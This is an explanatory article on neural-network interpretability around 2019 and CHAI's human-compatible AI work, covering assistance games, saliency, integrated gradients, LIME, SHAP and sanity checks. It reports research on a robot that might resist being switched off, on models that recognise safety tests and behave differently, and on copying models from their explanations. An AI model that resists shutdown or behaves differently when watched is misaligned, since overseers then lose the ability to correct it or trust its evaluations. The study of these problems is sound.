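# Neural network interpretability around early 2019 and the goal of human-compatible AI

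## What did interpretability and human-compatible AI mean in early 2019?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained model does and how it produces its outputs. Human-compatible AI is AI built to help people realise their own preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. The second term comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley.

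In early 2019, interpretability and human-compatible AI overlapped only a little. Interpretability was already a big field. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) reported more than 20,000 publications on Google Scholar from the previous five years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was a few dozen people, most of them working on how a machine could learn what a person wants. Both groups faced the same difficulty with neural networks, the technology behind most AI of the period. Engineers could measure how often a network got the right answer, but they could rarely explain why.

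### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Its building block, the unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and one more constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. A common rule changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 2, weights of 1 and −0.3, and a bias of 0.2, the sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. Because the sum is positive, the unit outputs 0.1, which is called its activation for those inputs.

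The units are arranged in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the colour values of every pixel, each later layer receives the previous layer's activations, and the last layer outputs one score per category, such as zebra, barbell or teapot. A layer's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Image classifiers in 2019 commonly had tens of millions of weights.

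Those weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The engineer picks a loss function, L, which is high when the network's answers on labelled examples are wrong and low when they are right. For each weight w, the computer calculates the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this over many batches of examples until the loss stops falling. Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and calculate a gradient with respect to the input, which shows how much the zebra score would rise if one pixel became a little brighter. Several interpretability methods start from this input gradient.

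In *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, a January 2019 interview in Quanta Magazine, the Google Brain researcher Been Kim said that the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun considered trained neural networks already "superinterpretable" because anyone can look up the value at every node. Kim replied that people do not think in pixel values and instead talk about things like a dog with puffy hair.

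If a lender's scoring formula subtracts ten points for each late payment, a borrower can understand that number as a reason for the score. A weight deep inside a neural network is harder to interpret because it links one unnamed unit to another, and its contribution depends on what both units respond to, which in turn depends on thousands of other weights. Training optimizes only for a low loss, not for parts that match human ideas. Quanta Magazine gave the example of Deep Patient, a 2015 system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that identified patients at risk of conditions such as liver cancer and schizophrenia. No one could tell exactly which features of the patient records it relied on.

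### An objective the machine does not know

CHAI was concerned with the objective itself. On its website, CHAI describes a "problem of control": if machines come to exceed people across a wide range of tasks, people will not be able to predict the machines' solutions, some of which may do irreversible harm. The group wants to turn AI research towards systems whose behaviour is provably beneficial.

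Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the fault to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine objectives and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve them. A reinforcement learner, for example, receives a reward function and learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. This works in artificial settings such as chess. Elsewhere, Russell argues, people almost never manage to write down what they want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue the faulty version more effectively. His present-day example is the software that selects social media content to get clicks, since one way to get more of them is to change users until they become easier to predict.

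Russell proposes three principles as a replacement. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An earlier version of the principles, in his *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, used "values" instead of "preferences" and also included the point that the machine has no innate wish to protect itself.

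The idea also applies to ordinary image classifiers. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of talk slides that appeared in February 2019, points out that engineers typically train classifiers with a loss that treats every mistake as equally bad. Labelling a person as a gorilla then counts as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Under the new model, the classifier would be uncertain about how bad each mistake is, answer "don't know" when a mistake might be grave, and ask people for more guidance.

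### Paperclips and staples

The assistance game is the formal version of the three principles. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which is also the title of their paper. A human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, their actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it revises as it watches the human act.

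In their plainest example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. It starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. In his slides, Russell set θ at 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 49 cents and a staple 51.

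| The human makes | Worth | The robot infers and makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | staples preferred: 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | little preference: 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | paperclips preferred: 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

A human working alone would make two staples. With the robot watching, that choice would mislead it, so the human does better to give up two cents and teach the robot by making one of each. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. Teaching is therefore better when 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, which means θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being better when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554.

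Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that a sensible person in an assistance game does not act as though the machine were absent. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, had assumed that the person does.

Uncertainty also changes how the robot treats its off-switch. Suppose the robot can take an action whose value to the human is U, switch itself off (value 0), or wait and let the human decide. A human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than the expected value of acting or switching off. If the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once has an expected value of 2 and waiting has an expected value of 6.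 A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting.

These proofs assume that the human knows U and responds sensibly, and that the robot's starting distribution is reasonable. In *Progress Report*, CHAI's four-year review, Russell (2020) concedes that a robot with a badly chosen starting distribution could wrongly come to believe that it knows human preferences perfectly and then resist being switched off.

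### Where interpretability stood at CHAI

In the paperclip game, anyone can inspect the robot's belief about what the human wants, because it is a probability distribution over one number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs only this belief and the current state of the world. When engineers train a neural network to play such a game, any estimate it forms of what the human wants is somewhere in its activations, without a label.

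Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI who summarised new alignment research weekly in his *Alignment Newsletter*, raised this gap in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want.) He said the theory might guarantee good behaviour, but real systems would probably use neural nets "and other messy stuff", and it was unclear whether the guarantees would still hold. He listed transparency as one way to check.

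CHAI had made a more general case for interpretability some years before. Its *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, a reading list with entries up to 2016, lists "Transparency" among the open technical problems of human-compatible AI, alongside preference inference, robustness and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). It gives the example of a doctor who receives a counterintuitive recommendation from a diagnostic system. Even if the system has an impeccable record, an explanation may help the doctor catch a rare but serious error, above all when the system can also indicate how far to trust it over the doctor's own judgement. Explanations also give engineers a better sense of what principles, if any, lie behind the system's decisions.

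Understanding therefore offers "a second way to evaluate a system's performance", besides waiting to see the results. Waiting is good enough for most software, because a mistake such as a bad film recommendation does little harm. But CHAI argued that for a system whose decisions could affect the whole world, the results might arrive too late to serve as a test. The argument holds only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the system actually computes, a condition not stated in the bibliography. An explanation that merely sounds right would tempt the doctor to accept the rare error.

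Most of the reading under that heading came from people with other purposes. It included early work on saliency maps, studies of game-playing networks, and two papers on Whyline, a tool for programmers that cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight in one study. CHAI did little work on interpretability. Russell's 2020 review lists it as one of the centre's topics, but reports only one line of such work, under "Other research outputs", about making deep networks more modular. None of the headings in the review's future plans mentions interpretability.

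### What researchers meant by "interpretability"

Interpretability had no agreed meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term. He argued that people want interpretations when the quantity a model optimises differs from what its users care about, which is close to Russell's diagnosis. For example, a hiring algorithm should account for ethics and the law as well as productivity, but nobody knows how to write ethics into a loss function. Lipton also cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

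Doshi-Velez and Kim called this gap incompleteness and distinguished it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain a missile's estimated position is, but they have no such figure for a goal that somebody left out of the specification. Their examples include safety, since no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and mismatched objectives, such as a clinical system that optimises cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the pills.

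By comparison, the assistance game looks like an attempt to turn incompleteness into uncertainty by putting a probability distribution over the preferences nobody wrote down. This works only as far as the distribution covers what people want, and explanation is still needed where it does not.

Lipton divided the field in two. Transparency concerns how a model works, and it comes in three strengths:

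- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the weights and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

Neural networks lack algorithmic transparency. A linear formula, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has it because its training provably settles on one solution. But a linear formula can still fall short on simulatability and decomposability. If it has thousands of inputs, nobody can work through it. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age and infancy.

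Post hoc explanation, Lipton's other category, leaves the model unchanged and explains its decisions afterwards, using words, pictures or similar cases. People explain themselves in a similar way, without access to the workings of their own brains. Engineers need not give up accuracy to use this approach, but designers may optimise for explanations that please people. Lipton compared this to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

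Explanations need testing because they can please people without informing them. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and thought that most researchers relied on knowing it when they saw it. They proposed three levels of test. Application-grounded evaluation tests real experts on the real task, for example by measuring whether doctors diagnose better with the explanation than without it. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and scores a formal stand-in such as the depth of a decision tree. It avoids the expense of human experiments, but is weak evidence unless earlier human studies have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding.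 The scheme caught on, and by the next year surveys such as *Explaining Explanations* (2018) were describing it to new readers.

### The questions the methods tried to answer

*A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) sorted methods by the question they address, which is more useful to a newcomer than sorting by technique. Methods for the neural networks of early 2019 addressed roughly five questions.

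- What in the input mattered? Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores make a saliency map, a picture of which pixels counted.
- What do the units respond to? Researchers look for the feature, such as an edge, a texture or a dog's face, that makes a unit or a group of units activate strongly.
- Which concepts are present? A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, tests whether those activations contain some piece of information that people have a name for.
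- What is an agent after? This applies to networks that act, in games or in robots, and that may have picked up a goal other than the intended one.
- What algorithm is running? Here the aim is mechanistic transparency, an understanding of what the parts compute and how they combine.

The first question is usually local in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, meaning it concerns one decision, such as a bank's refusal of a particular loan. The last is global, and an answer would cover inputs nobody has tried yet. CHAI's argument about systems too dangerous to judge by their results depends on global answers.

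### Who wanted explanations, and why

Few of the people doing this research had such systems in mind. Courts were using algorithms to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and accuracy figures could not show whether the predictions discriminated by race. The credit-scoring company FICO had kept to a simple statistical model partly because people could interpret it. Many researchers read a new European Union regulation, due to apply from 2018, as creating a "right to explanation" for people affected by automated decisions, although Lipton noted that nobody had settled what form the explanation should take or how to prove it correct. The US military research agency DARPA was funding a programme called XAI, for "explainable AI". By January 2019, Quanta Magazine reported, interpretability had moved from the fringes of machine-learning research to its centre.

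Kim described two branches of the field in that interview. In one, researchers study the network scientifically. In the other, which is her own, they seek just enough understanding to use a tool safely. She compared this to using a chainsaw. She does not know how hers works, but she knows from the manual how to avoid cutting off her fingers, and she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw. She rejected the idea that the aim was to make people trust AI. She said that people are easily fooled into trust, and that interpretability should help them see when a system is unsafe.

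The chainsaw comparison suits a tool whose dangers are already known and documented. Similarly, Kim's doctor checks whether a cancer model uses fused glands, the patient's age and past chemotherapy, as she would, and whether it is wrongly responding to a bluish tint in the image. CHAI's doctor has a harder job because the system's recommendation goes against her judgement but may well be right, and a list of the factors she already believes in will not show which of them is right.

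In April 2019, Shah said in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* that there was "tons and tons" of technical research on interpretability, but not much from the standpoint of alignment. When the host, Lucas Perry, suggested that the interpretability of neural networks was basically nowhere, Shah agreed. People had tried saliency maps, pictures of what units respond to, and networks that make up explanations after the fact. None seemed especially good to him, though some gave more insight than researchers had had before. He also warned against repairing a system repeatedly until the tools stopped finding faults. This was his spoken opinion and not a survey, but he regularly read across all of alignment research, which he estimated at most a tenth of the people in the field did.

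In the first Future of Life Institute episode, Shah had called interpretability useful to almost every other approach to safety, though not a solution by itself. If an AI assistant buys apples, for example, its owner would like to know whether it did so because it had seen her eat apples or because the purchase earned some company a profit. Yet when Perry asked what people should read, Shah could think of nothing devoted to why alignment needed interpretability, only a blog post by the researcher Paul Christiano that touched on it. Most of the progress he knew of was in image classifiers, where researchers were usually trying to fix an immediate fault, such as a network labelling anyone sitting at a computer as a man because it based the label on the computer.

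## Which parts of an input led to a decision?

Attribution methods score parts of an input, such as the pixels or patches of an image or the words of a text. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP cover the main ideas of the period.

### The gradient as a saliency map

In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how much the corresponding pixel affects the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended this idea to deep networks. Near a particular image I₀, a network's score S for a category is approximately linear, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b. The weights w are the input gradient, ∂S/∂I, at I₀.

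To draw the map, the computer scores the image, picks the top category and calculates the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. Each pixel has three colour values, so the method keeps the largest of the three gradients, ignoring their signs. Bright points on the map mark pixels where a small change would move the score a lot.

Simonyan and his co-authors expected those pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their program drew boxes around objects using saliency maps from a network trained only on category labels. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was also trained on the locations of objects. So the maps contained information about where objects were. CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* gave the paper its top priority rating.

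### When the gradient is zero

A gradient shows what a small change would do now, which can differ from what produced the output in the first place. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns x no importance, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 without it. Researchers call this saturation. In an image network, it can hide the strongest evidence. If a zebra's stripes have already raised part of the network to its maximum output, making them slightly bolder changes nothing.

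Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The score for part i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that part i has moved.

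For f with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the position on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

That match is an example of completeness, the property that the scores of all the parts add up to F(x) − F(x′). The computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. If the total of the scores is not close to F(x) − F(x′), the approximation needs more points.

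The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline for f is 1 instead of 0, the output does not change between baseline and input, and x gets a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image for pictures or a vector of zeros for text. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 in the formula, so its score is always zero, even if the network recognises a panda by its black patches.

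The team chose its method based on its mathematical properties because it could not find a trustworthy experimental test. One common test scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls. But the output may fall only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data.

Researchers used integrated gradients to find faults in two networks. One, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the other, a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

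### LIME: imitate the model near one input

Gradients require access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs and so works on any classifier. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts missing. In an image, LIME paints the missing patches grey.
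3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few parts, for example ten.

The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe a simple approximation of the model that should be accurate near this input but may be inaccurate elsewhere.

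In one experiment, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on its test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored lower on the original test (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%). Most lay people who saw explanations from both versions picked the second as the better one.

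In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME is well suited to faults like this one, where the cause is a patch of background that anyone could recognise.

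Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that do not suit LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label. A linear formula can also imitate the model poorly when the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the input. Sundararajan's team added that LIME can fail on saturated functions, because all the altered copies of the input may fall on the flat part of the function.

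### SHAP: share the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, which is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. SHAP adds the features one at a time, credits each with the change it causes in the output, and averages that credit over every possible order.

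For example, the logical function AND outputs 1 when features A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. If A is added first, the output stays at 0 and A gets no credit. Adding B then raises the output to 1, so B gets all the credit. In the opposite order, A gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets a credit of 0.5.

For any number of features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

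where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. With two features, each of the two possible sets has a weight of 1/2. For A in the AND function this gives ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights can break these conditions. If LIME gave equal weight to all four combinations of A and B, its best linear fit would be −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B. With both A and B present, this fit predicts 0.75, but the true output is 1, so it breaks the first condition. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values.

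Each feature gets 0.5 if a missing feature is treated as absent. SHAP usually treats it as unknown and averages over its likely values. Suppose A and B are each present half the time, independently. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0.25. It rises to 0.5 when one is known to be present, and to 1 when both are. A feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so each gets the average, 0.375. So SHAP also has a baseline, which comes from the data.

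An exact calculation is rarely possible, since 20 features already have more than a million combinations. SHAP therefore estimates the result from a sample of combinations, often assuming that the features are independent. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that some combinations may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

Two reasonable methods can also give different answers. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input that sets the result, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan's team favoured integrated gradients but acknowledged that preferring either answer was "somewhat subjective".

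### What the scores leave out

| Method | What a part's score means, for one input |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output would change if this part changed slightly |
| Integrated gradients | This part's share of the change in output between the baseline and the input |
| LIME | This part's coefficient in a simple formula that imitates the model nearby |
| SHAP | The change in expected output from learning this part, averaged over all orders |

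None of these scores describes the steps between input and output. The function OR, which outputs 1 when at least one feature is present, also gives 0.5 to A and 0.5 to B when both are present. When a bank's model refuses a loan, "high debt" and "low income" might score 0.5 each. These scores don't show whether the applicant must fix one problem or both. Fixing one is enough if the model refuses only when both are present (AND), but not if either is sufficient for a refusal (OR).

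Integrated gradients leaves out, by design, the steps a network takes to reach its output. Its inventors required that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they calculate that output. They acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

All four methods are also local, meaning that they explain one decision and give no guarantee about the next. Ribeiro's team partly addressed this with a procedure that picks a small, varied set of examples for people to inspect, but a fault that appears in none of them stays hidden. Tests published in 2018 found a more basic problem, which is that some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

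The missing steps matter for human-compatible AI. In Shah's example of the assistant that buys apples, attribution might show that the decision depended on an email from a shop, but not whether the assistant took the email as evidence of what its owner wanted or simply obeyed it.

### How explanations reveal the model

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), co-written by CHAI researchers, showed that anyone who can request enough gradient explanations of a model can copy it. Smitha Milli, a doctoral student at CHAI, presented the work in Atlanta in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to CHAI (2019). Her co-authors included Anca Dragan, who had also helped to introduce the assistance game.

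A linear model gives itself away at once, because its gradient is its list of weights. One explanation reveals the whole model.

The paper's main theorem covers networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of h ReLU units, f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0). Each unit is on for some inputs and off for others, so the units' boundaries divide the input space into regions. Inside each region, f is linear and its gradient is constant. The algorithm moves along a random line and searches for places where the gradient jumps. Each jump means that one unit has switched on or off, and the change in the gradient gives that unit's weights, up to sign. After finding all h units, the algorithm recovers the signs by solving a set of linear equations.

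For example, let f(x) = 2·max(x₁, 0) + 3·max(x₂, 0). When both inputs are positive, the gradient is (2, 3), and when only x₂ is positive, it is (0, 3). The difference, (2, 0), is the first unit's contribution to the gradient.

With high probability this takes at most on the order of h log h queries, regardless of d. A copier who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dh queries, because each output is a single number while a gradient contains d numbers. The difference is large for a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, which has 78,500 weights to recover. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights, and it does not extend to deeper networks.

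For deeper networks, the team used a simpler approach, training a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. They tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

| Network and task | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10 | 1,000 |
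| Convolutional network, photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger photograph classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to make cleaner maps, revealed practically as much about the model as raw gradients did.

Even when the queries were random noise instead of realistic images, a copy of the convolutional digit network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries that returned only outputs. Knowing the type of network helped more, and gradients were of little use for copying VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

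Milli and colleagues wrote about companies that want to keep their models secret. Their paper does not discuss the control of advanced AI, but it is relevant to oversight because a company with a secret to protect has a reason to refuse explanations to users and outside examiners. The paper also shows that having enough information to copy a network is different from understanding it, since ten gradients can be enough to make a copy that is as hard to read as the original.

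Later work confirmed the risk. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Attackers have copied models using LIME and SHAP as well as gradients, and have used explanations to work out private facts about the people in the data. In one study, 100 queries with explanations were enough to copy a simple model for breast cancer data, but the same approach failed on images. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting. Withholding explanations is not a complete defence, since attackers can sometimes construct their own from the model's outputs.

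### Attribution on language models

Researchers still use the methods of 2013 to 2017 on language models. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), for instance, describes a tool that shows users which words of a prompt shaped the reply. The tool offers gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion, which removes part of the input and measures how the output changes.

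One practical use is context attribution, which traces an answer back to the documents a model received with the question. *TokenShapley* (2025) does this with Shapley values for single tokens. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose which combinations of passages to test next, which reduces the number of queries by up to 30%. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how researchers check such scores: they delete the top-ranked passages and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. The result is harder to interpret when the model learned the answer in training and would give it without the passage.

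Language models also raise a problem that image classifiers did not have, because every token they write becomes an input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French. Integrated gradients attributes the last word, "noir", mainly to the French words before it. If the researcher holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, the attribution goes to "black". Across 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the question hardly mattered, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

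Completeness can also fail. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The model can switch sub-networks abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and the scores then no longer add up properly. Choosing a baseline is also harder for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models never learn to read a vector of zeros as missing information. The paper's model learned by filling in hidden words, so it has a token that means "nothing known at this position".

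Researchers have also used attribution in safety testing, where results mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked small language models to judge whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and applied integrated gradients to two of them. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution signal, and many of them were formatting marks such as multiple-choice brackets. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary then had another model rewrite prompts to remove wording that suggested a test. Across six models, this changed the verdict from test to real use in 48% of cases on average. This gives some support to the attribution scores, although rewriting a prompt also changes other things.

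Newer methods trace influence through longer stretches of text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores how much each step of a model's written reasoning affects later steps, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's reply back through earlier turns of a conversation. Both work only with text, while other methods apply attribution inside the network. The most prominent of these, the attribution graphs of 2025, map how internal features influence each other.

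The old methods have had modest success there. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to 116 internal features of a language model, then altered the features to measure their effects. In the simpler of its two set-ups, the importance scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the measured effects. The correlation was about zero for whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

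## Could the explanations be trusted, or was it better to build readable models?

At first, researchers judged saliency maps largely by eye. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlighted the bird, it looked right. From 2018 several teams ran stricter tests of faithfulness, checking whether a map depended on anything the network had learned. Many popular methods did badly, and some researchers concluded that it would be better to build readable models from the start.

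### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways.

In one test they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and redrew the map at each stage. For Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, this took 17 stages. In the other test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten seven might be labelled "two", and trained a new network on them. That network memorised its training images with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new ones. Its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

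The team tried the gradient, integrated gradients and several other methods. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU unit on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels and produces a coarse blob. Guided GradCAM multiplies these two maps together.

| Method | What happened when the weights became random |
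|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | The map changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | The map stayed the same (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | The map stayed the same (fail) |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | The signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained (mixed) |

The mixed result arises because integrated gradients, with a black baseline, always gives black pixels a score of zero. In a picture of a white digit on black, only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score, so even random gradients produce a picture of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

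Maps from guided backpropagation closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained network. The team worked out why this can happen in a network with a single layer of small filters. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. Across a patch of plain sky, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a bird's wing, the pattern of units changes and the gradient changes with it, so the bird's outline appears in the map even though the network has learned nothing about birds.

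The practical danger is clearest in medicine. If a saliency map of a CT scan stays the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the right diagnosis.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a map can change with the weights and still mislead. Failures are also open to argument, because an ordinary photograph has one obvious object, so a good map of a trained network may resemble a map of an untrained one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on these tasks, and the guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object that mattered.

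### Removing the pixels that mattered

A more direct test is to delete the pixels a method ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls. Sundararajan's team had rejected this test because the altered images look strange, and that alone may make a network fail. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by retraining the network on the altered images, a method they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the one on sanity checks.

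ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. The team compared each method with two controls that do not depend on the network: removing pixels at random, and removing the edges that a standard filter detects. The team tested 18 methods on three photograph collections and trained five networks for every setting.

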